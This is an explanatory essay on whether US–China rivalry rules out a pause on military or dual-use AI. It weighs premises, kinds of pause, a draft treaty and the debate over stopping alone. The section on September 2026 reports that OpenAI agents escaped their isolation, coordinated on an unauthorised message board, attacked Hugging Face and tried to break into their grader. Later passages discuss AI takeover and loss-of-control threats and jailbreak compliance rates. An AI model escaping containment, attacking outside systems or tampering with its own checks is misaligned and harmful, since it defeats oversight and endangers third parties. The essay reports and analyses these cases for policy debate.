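# Does rivalry between the United States and China make a pause on military or dual-use AI unworkable?

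## The argument and what "pause" can mean

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate, time-limited stop to developing or deploying it. Researchers and campaigners have proposed various forms of pause since 2023, mainly because they fear that AI is improving faster than anyone is learning to control it. A common reply in the United States is that China would carry on. On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would then "lose our edge to China", with serious results for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

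Johnson's position was less absolute than the slogan. He told the same reporters that companies that wanted to slow down should do so, and he spoke well of independent auditors. He also expected President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another" on AI when they met later that month. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the argument. If every American laboratory slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much of its edge as if Congress had ordered it, and commitments from Xi are worth having only if China might keep them. Part of Johnson's objection was to regulation itself, which he told CNN could "smother American innovation", and that objection does not depend on rivalry with China.

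### September 2026

The question became pressing that month because of an accident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 8 July OpenAI had begun cybersecurity experiments with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction. OpenAI gave more than a thousand transcripts to two non-profits, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had got round the barriers meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some also tried to break into the software that graded their work. The damage was small. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI nonetheless paused parts of its work on frontier models, the most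 capable models of their time.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, wrote in support and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Little of this was new. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) lists earlier resignations over the same fear, going back to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, and a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a catastrophe of this kind a probability of 5 to 10%. But Coxon's post reached a larger audience, with some 170 million views.

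Then, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one at OpenAI, could within six to twelve months seize control of computers across the whole internet. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Johnson was answering them.

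### The five premises

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had made the same case on the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Remarks like these give a conclusion and leave out much of the reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI decides military and economic power.
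2. China will not stop if America does.
3. A one-party state, in which a single party holds power and no opposition may replace it, cannot be trusted to keep a bargain.
4. Cheating could not be detected in time.
5. Falling behind is worse than the risks of going on.

Bessent's remarks contain the first, second and fifth premises. Those are enough to reject an unconditional American halt, but not an agreement, because the second premise covers only what China would do if America stopped on its own. China might continue in that case, yet be willing to stop if America made its own halt depend on it. Ruling out an agreement also requires premises about trust and detection.

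The argument also needs premises 3 and 4 together, because the less a country can check on its rival, the more it has to trust it. If American inspectors could spot a secret Chinese project early enough for American companies to catch up, the character of the Chinese state would matter much less. If one-party states keep arms agreements about as well as other states do, rough checks might be enough. Amodei wants a slowdown but shares part of the worry. He would have democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible", and he warns that compliance will be hard to verify.

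How quickly cheating must be detected to count as "in time" in premise 4 depends on how soon a secret lead would turn into power that the other side could not match. Premise 4 therefore depends on a strong reading of premise 1. There would be time for slow inspections if an AI lead gave a modest advantage for a year, but almost none if it settled the contest within weeks.

Premise 5 compares two risks, and Bessent stated only one of them. The other is Hubinger's figure, a one-in-ten chance of human extinction. Someone who believes both men has to ask whether coming second to China is worse than that chance, and how much a given pause would change either risk. They could consistently dread a Chinese lead and still accept a pause too short to produce one.

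"Unworkable" therefore follows only if the premises hold for the kind of pause in question.

### Kinds of pause

In a CNN interview, Johnson rejected a moratorium that Congress would impose on American companies. The interviewer, Jake Tapper, had been pressing him about the company heads' call for a global slowdown. The two proposals differ in who would have to slow down, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

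In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops regardless of what the others do. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI partially halted its frontier work without asking anything of Anthropic or any Chinese laboratory. A national pause would need a law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, with prison sentences of 20 years, though a ban with no end date goes further than a pause. The argument from China is strongest against a unilateral pause, because it requires only premises 1, 2 and 5 and doesn't depend on whether Beijing keeps its promises.

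A conditional pause also begins with one side stopping, but that side resumes if the others do not follow within a stated time. Congress might, for example, forbid American companies for six months to train any model with more compute than the largest existing one had used. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI. The ban would lapse after six months unless Beijing had imposed the same limit. Even if premise 2 were entirely true, America's loss would be limited to whatever ground it gave up in those six months. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on the size of America's lead and on how quickly its companies could start again.

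In a mutual pause, rivals agree to stop together. The best-known proposal for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories kept training. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is about how the laboratories would have used the time, not about China. A mutual pause between Washington and Beijing would face the problem of rivalry, and whether it could work depends largely on premises 3 and 4.

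Pacing means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but spend longer making them safe, and would let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, traces the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually invent the technology, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow it down. This is a fair objection to a permanent halt, but a weaker one to a halt of fixed length, which, like pacing, would only delay the invention. Pacing does make the argument from China a matter of degree, since a country with a lead can give up part of it and remain ahead.

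The last kind, a use limit, bans one use of a technology but leaves its development free. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to train a smaller model or buy fewer chips as a result. Premises 1 and 5 barely apply to such a rule unless the forbidden use would itself bring a large advantage, and each government has its own reason to fear a machine that launches missiles by mistake. Doubts remain about whether each side would act in good faith and whether violations could be detected.

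### Dual use

Pausing military AI alone is difficult because it is hard to tell apart from other AI. Much of AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a company's engineer can use a model to find a software flaw and repair it, but a spy or a criminal can use the model to find the same flaw and break in, and they all do the same work until the flaw is found.

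On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests of how well AI models can break into a company network. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated network that the institute had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy had strong security controls and no such path, so a model had to work out for itself how to break in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

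Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments on it and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks. The conditions favoured the models because a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended and no human defenders opposed them. The institute had also switched off their cyber safeguards, and it cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

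The safeguards limit what users can get from the models, but the skill remains when the safeguards are off. A pause that covered weapons laboratories but exempted commercial ones would not have affected these models, because a commercial company made them for general use.

Defenders want the same skill, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, has backed the use of AI to search the government's own networks for weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that one project, planned as a four-week pilot, grew into a search of live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The centre expects defenders to keep an advantage if they invest, because they own the systems and can change them. For now, the balance looks worse. In September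 Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

A halt to new models would withhold better tools from both attackers and defenders, but attackers would keep the ones they already have. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on how fast defenders can fix the vulnerabilities that today's models have found. Because better models would also help defenders, each government has a defensive reason to keep developing them, which its rival cannot easily distinguish from an offensive one.

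### A "new cold war"

People who call the rivalry between the United States and China a "new cold war" mean a long contest in which two great powers with opposed political systems compete in arms and technology and for allies, without open war between them. They are comparing it to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. China, like the Soviet Union, is a nuclear power ruled by a communist party, so the comparison is natural, but it fails in at least two ways that matter for a pause.

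Trade is one difference between this rivalry and the Cold War. American goods trade with China was about $580 billion in 2024, whereas trade with the Soviet Union never passed a few billion dollars a year. Each country now depends on goods the other can withhold. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Beijing restricts exports of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. Either could punish a broken agreement economically, which Washington and Moscow could hardly do to each other. But this dependence also gives both governments a reason to become self-sufficient, especially in chips, and so to compete harder.

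The other difference is that private companies are developing the technology. In the first cold war, governments commissioned and owned nuclear warheads, so a government that agreed to build fewer could give the order. Frontier models belong to companies that sell access to them and would lose income by stopping. Connor Martin describes the American laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain if all held back but none dares to go first. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown. Spending on AI equipment and buildings may reach 2.5% of American output in 2027, so the losses from a halt would spread well beyond the AI companies.

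Coxon gave the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as his reason for resigning. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so some of the pressure against a pause comes from inside the United States.

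## The case that no pause is possible while China is a one-party state

Opponents of a pause tend to conflate two claims. One is that a pause is infeasible because some country or company would refuse to join or would cheat. The other is that a pause is undesirable, so America should carry on even if it could get everyone to stop. Reliable inspections would make a pause much more feasible without making it desirable.

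Nikesh Arora, who runs the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, told CNBC in September that a slowdown was "unrealistic" and that he doubted Washington and Beijing could coordinate one (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*). Max Hodak, who heads the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected to the goal itself, and his objection would apply even if every country were a democracy. On a panel in November with Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had called for a pause, Hodak said that a ban on training AI would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

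Some people who fear AI still reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", two months after his call for a slower pace. He gave three reasons, of which only the first concerns China: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely.

### The premises in their holders' words

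Trump expressed premise 1, that AI decides military and economic power, when he told reporters on 13 September, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Five days earlier, Bessent had said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already argued, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, that Chinese dominance of AI was the technology's greatest risk. He wanted the West to win outright, as Ronald Reagan had meant to win the Cold War. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that he expected AI to take over AI research and make many years of progress in one or less. A short lead at that moment would then grow into a huge one,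 and he compared its military value to the technological edge with which America defeated Iraq in 1991. If he is right, a six-month delay could set a country back by far more than six months of progress.

The premise also has a commercial form. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by owning the system on which everyone else builds, and that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months. This is a better argument against heavy rules on releasing models than against a pause in training, since American companies could still give away their existing models during a pause.

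Premise 2 is that China will not stop if America does. J. D. Vance, the Vice-President, raised this as a possibility in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government might pause AI if it seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. By September 2026 Bessent was stating the premise as a certainty. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, had already done so in March, when he said that America's adversaries would build AI weapons and use them: "I don't think this is an opinion. I think this is a fact" (interview in Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*).

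Beijing's public response gave them some support. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the Chinese foreign ministry rejected calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering" in the week of Amodei's first essay. But Washington rejected the same calls that week. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, notes that Trump described them as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media described them as an American strategy of containment. An official in Beijing could have cited Trump's remarks as proof that America would never stop.

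People whose argument depends on premise 3, that nobody can trust a one-party state to keep a bargain, offer little direct defence of it. Karp came close in an interview with Wright (2023), *The leading light in Kyiv’s fight against war crimes*, when he said it would be "impossible for China, Russia and America to coordinate effectively". But he gave as his reason that the three have different economic and political interests, a reason that would apply to rivals under any form of government.

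Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on the contest with China published in May 2026, gives more concrete evidence. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. Chinese laboratories have also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. These cases show Chinese companies dodging American restrictions, but they do not show Beijing breaking a promise. The usual precedent for such a breach is Soviet cheating on arms treaties.

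The smuggling is better evidence for premise 4, that cheating would escape notice until too late. If Washington loses track of chips that American companies design, it will struggle to count the ones in Chinese data centres. Inspectors inside China would not see everything either, because Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asia, on chips that Washington bars from export to China, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. But reporters and prosecutors discovered the smuggling and the overseas training without any right of inspection. How much more a treaty would let governments detect is a technical question, and Hodak's worry about surveillance suggests that free countries might not want the most thorough kind of verification.

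People who hold premise 5, that falling behind is worse than the risks of going on, argue for it in two ways. Trump denies the risks. He said in Ireland that the people asking for guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen", and the next day he told a conference that robots would not take over the world. On that view, even a modest loss to China outweighs the danger. Bessent had instead ranked the risks in June, putting China getting ahead first (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

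Karp and Anthropic accept that AI is dangerous but consider a Chinese victory worse. Gizmodo reported that Karp acknowledged the "huge dangers" of surveillance, but said that either America or China would dominate and that "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead".

Anthropic says the form of government matters because powerful AI may remove a limit on what rulers can do. Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression.

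China's one-party rule therefore matters more to premise 5 than to premise 3. Anthropic fears what the Communist Party would do if it won, and that fear would apply even if China kept every treaty it signed. This is a strong reason not to let China win, but a weaker reason to refuse a halt that binds both sides, because such a halt would bring the party no closer to winning.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

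Anthropic's paper starts from the premise that American AI is at least several months ahead of China's. It argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed that close by obtaining American chips, through smuggling or overseas data centres, and by distilling American models. In its favoured scenario, Washington blocks both practices and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. This lead attracts allies and talented researchers, so it grows.

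In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up for that by adopting them faster in its economy and army. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate systems across the developing world, and the army's hackers gain access to more of the infrastructure that other countries depend on.

Both scenarios assume that compute matters more than any other ingredient, that AI able to transform the economy will arrive by 2028, and that American policy determines the gap. Neither includes a halt by either country.

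Anthropic nonetheless supports talks with China on safety, and expects them to go best when America is far ahead. Part of its reasoning is that in a close race, a country's companies release models before testing them properly, and its government hesitates to impose rules that might lose it the lead. A country 18 months ahead could spend six of those months on safety and still be in front. Aschenbrenner had made much the same point in 2024.

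The rest of the paper's argument is that a commanding lead would give America the bargaining power to offer Beijing incentives to cooperate. This part is less convincing. A country that is falling further behind has good reason to accept a freeze, which stops the gap from widening, while the leader gives up the chance to extend its lead. America might therefore be best placed to obtain a halt when it least wanted one, and Anthropic doesn't say how large a lead America should have before it stops building and starts bargaining. Beijing might also see tighter chip controls followed by an offer of talks as a plan to keep it permanently behind.

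The paper argues more convincingly against a unilateral pause. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the world may get the same dangerous systems a little later from people less able to control them. The comparison makes American developers look somewhat more careful than they are, since the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

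### The military case for keeping a lead

An army that is six months behind when a war starts may not have time to catch up, whereas a company that far behind can win its customers back. An enemy that knows about the gap also has a reason to attack before it closes. Military planners therefore prepare for what a rival could do and give little weight to what it has promised.

Karp told Wright that the ability to wage "algorithmic warfare" would come to matter as much as having nuclear weapons. His example was Ukraine, whose army had been using Palantir's software for months to target Russian tanks and artillery. Part of the advantage is speed. If one side's software can locate an enemy gun and pass on its position in a minute, while the other side's officers need half an hour, the slower side will often fire after its target has moved.

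Drones add to the pressure because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. Where jamming is heavy, a drone that can steer and find targets by itself has an advantage. Such weapons would matter in a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, because most American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Washington Post that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned craft to hold up an invasion for a month while help arrived. Anthropic reports that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Karp wants America to develop autonomous weapons at full speed and thinks it will "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran at once (Fortune, 2024).

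The case is strongest for cyber operations, where software is the weapon and an army can put a new model to use in weeks. Anthropic asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Beijing could have searched American infrastructure for weaknesses before anyone in the United States had an equally good tool for fixing them. In the British tests on the Zero Energy network, newer models succeeded where the previous generation had failed.

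Drones depend much less on frontier models because they have to run their software on small onboard chips, so a ban on training the largest models would hardly affect them. The fear of a known lag applies only if a pause lasts long enough to create one. If both countries stop, the gap between their newest models stays roughly the same unless one of them cheats.

Some people who make the military case also oppose limits on how AI is used. Karp made his March remarks during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had refused to accept a ban on using Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Karp favoured limits on domestic agencies but wanted the Pentagon to have "wide license". Because of the rivalry with China, he rejected a rule that would not have slowed AI development.

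### Which pauses the argument rules out

Karp has twice said what would change his mind. In 2023 he said that if the West had no adversaries, "I'd be the first person arguing for a pause". That condition is of little use, because countries make arms agreements mainly with their adversaries and seldom need them with friends. In 2026 he gave a more useful one, saying he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if America knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build AI weapons. Inspections could in principle provide that knowledge, though Karp plainly does not expect them to.

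Another difficulty is his claim, in the 2023 interview, that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were "much harder to build and to wield in authoritarian contexts". If he was right, China would have gained little during the six-month pause then under discussion. Chinese laboratories have since come within months of the frontier, so the risk of pausing looks greater than he implied.

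Amodei has set the clearest condition. In early December he said he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He thought the chances "very low" but added that "we should try", as International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports. This seems to conflict with his statement a month earlier that pausing was undesirable, but his main objection was probably always to letting authoritarian states go first, which a global freeze would prevent. His November essay also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he did not make this unilateral pause conditional on China's actions.

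The administration's position is harder to determine. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces a post of 14 September in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the end of the month he had six American companies sign an accord on policing themselves, and by 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Yet in a CBS interview broadcast around the start of November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position". Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would compare methods of testing models and warn each other of serious incidents. He did not contradict himself, because he made no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary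 Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). But the warnings would be of little use unless each government believed some of what the other told it.

The administration has also not always acted as though any delay would be fatal. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cyber safeguards. This was a short pause in deployment, and Washington did not wait for China to match it. In December 2025 Trump had also announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead.

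None of these people explicitly makes a change of government in China a condition for a pause. No negotiator could meet such a condition, and applying it to the Soviet Union would have ruled out every arms agreement the United States signed with Moscow during the Cold War. Their arguments mainly count against the United States pausing alone for long enough to lose its lead. To rule out a mutual pause, they would have to show that China would refuse a serious offer or could cheat without being detected, and they mostly assume this. The objection that a pause would delay the benefits of AI applies to every kind of pause and doesn't depend on China.

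### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who make this case would lose money from a pause. Palantir told investors in 2020 that it wanted to be the "default operating system across the US government", and the Pentagon has used Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir's software. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund built around his forecasts. Anthropic's plans for its share sale pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The measures Anthropic recommends against Chinese laboratories would also hold back some of its cheapest competitors.

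The usual reply is that a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Whether Chinese laboratories keep training models does not depend on what Karp earns. Advocates of a slowdown are also accused of self-interest. David Sacks, the investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals, and said that AI companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took such calls as proof of a hoax. But people are usually more credible when they argue against their own financial interest.

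Vested interest matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim. Anyone can read what the Chinese foreign ministry says about a slowdown, but the companies know far more than anyone else about how good their unreleased models are and how fast AI is speeding up their research. How much would be lost in a six-month pause depends on both.

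## The case for a mutual halt, and for stopping first

Supporters of a halt doubt the assumption behind racing, that a very powerful AI system would serve the country that built it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. A system that escaped control would endanger everyone, including its makers. The Communist Party would gain nothing if a Chinese laboratory were the first to build such a system. On this view, China's leaders have a selfish reason to stop that does not depend on goodwill towards America or on how China chooses its rulers.

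If that is right, premise 5 loses most of its force, because falling behind is no worse than leading when neither side can control the winning system. Premise 2 looks weaker too, but only if the rulers believe in the danger. A leader in Beijing or Washington who trusts his own engineers to keep control will still think the race is worth winning.

Many people outside government say they support a halt. In October 2025 the organisers of the 2023 open letter released a new statement, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety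 Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. One signatory said in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The proposed ban has no end date, and scientists might never reach the consensus needed to lift it. The statement also does not specify who would enforce it.

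### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a government project to build superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions behind that plan and argue that they count against it. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require its abilities to grow too quickly for rivals to keep up. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival.

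Under those assumptions, Beijing would regard an American project close to success as a threat to China's existence. It might judge a limited war less dangerous than waiting, and use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this risk. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumptions. America might keep the project secret, which is hardly possible at the necessary scale. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race is close and America could lose it.

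Anthropic favours a scenario in which the United States has a commanding lead by 2028. But if AI is as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of that size would remove Beijing's hope of winning and give it more reason to strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the point to Taiwan, where a race would make a crisis more likely to turn into war.

Even if the United States finishes the project without a war, a system that could defeat a superpower's armies could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive advantage requires an abrupt growth in ability, which in theory is also when developers are most likely to lose control, and racing leaves them less time for precautions. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they say that anyone who believes AI could give a decisive advantage has to take the danger seriously.

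Even if the developers kept control of the AI, they or their superiors would hold power that Congress, the courts and the voters could not check. An American project could therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. Xi should worry too, because the people running a Chinese project might be able to displace him.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if each expected the other to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

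The argument works best against people who hold premise 1 in its strongest form. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can accept every step and still want America to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. Their claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI is less convincing, since the models that broke into the British test network came from ordinary commercial development.

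### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a mutual halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the text of a treaty with a commentary. Its parties would promise neither to build superintelligence nor to allow work that brings it materially closer. The limits on training are stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform:

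- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ban's threshold. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because no one knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be fatal. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

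The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years of research would let a developer achieve with 10^22 FLOP what had taken 10^24. Training runs too small to need permission would then produce models as capable as those the treaty was meant to prevent. A single discovery can also save years. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of seven.

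The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Each could check on the other by its own means as well as through the treaty's inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but did nothing to restrain others, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Treaty members would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that refuse to join, and could then impose sanctions. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the work.

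The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree on which methods work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, AI companies and their shareholders would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. Giving up the US lead is probably the main obstacle in Washington and part of the treaty's appeal to Beijing. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence, and warn that delay will make the full treaty harder because there will be more chips to find and perhaps secret data centres to hide them.

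### Alexander against stopping alone

Arms treaties take a long time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow negotiated START, which cut their nuclear arsenals, on and off for nine years. So several people who want a mutual halt have asked whether someone should stop before there is an agreement. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which acknowledges that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

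Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against stopping alone in *Against SURA*, an essay that set off a long dispute in early November. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition. Under it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their competitors do. Their worried employees, including those who work on safety, should resign. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to race on.

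Alexander wants a mutual pause but thinks it will probably not happen. His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the more careful companies to build as long a lead as they can and pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They would then use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up. Nobody could carry out this plan if the careful companies and their safety researchers had already left the field. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, agrees, and adds that a company needs a lead to afford expensive precautions. In June, when Anthropic called for a way to pause AI if systems began improving themselves too fast, it had similarly warned that unilateral slowdowns could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on (*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*,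 Irish Times, 2026).

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to racing by people who are sure they are the good side. He added that it would look much the same in practice as an openly nationalist plan to win. Officials in Beijing cannot tell whether an American company is building a lead for safety's sake or to dominate them, and Chinese developers can likewise tell themselves that they are building a lead for safety's sake.

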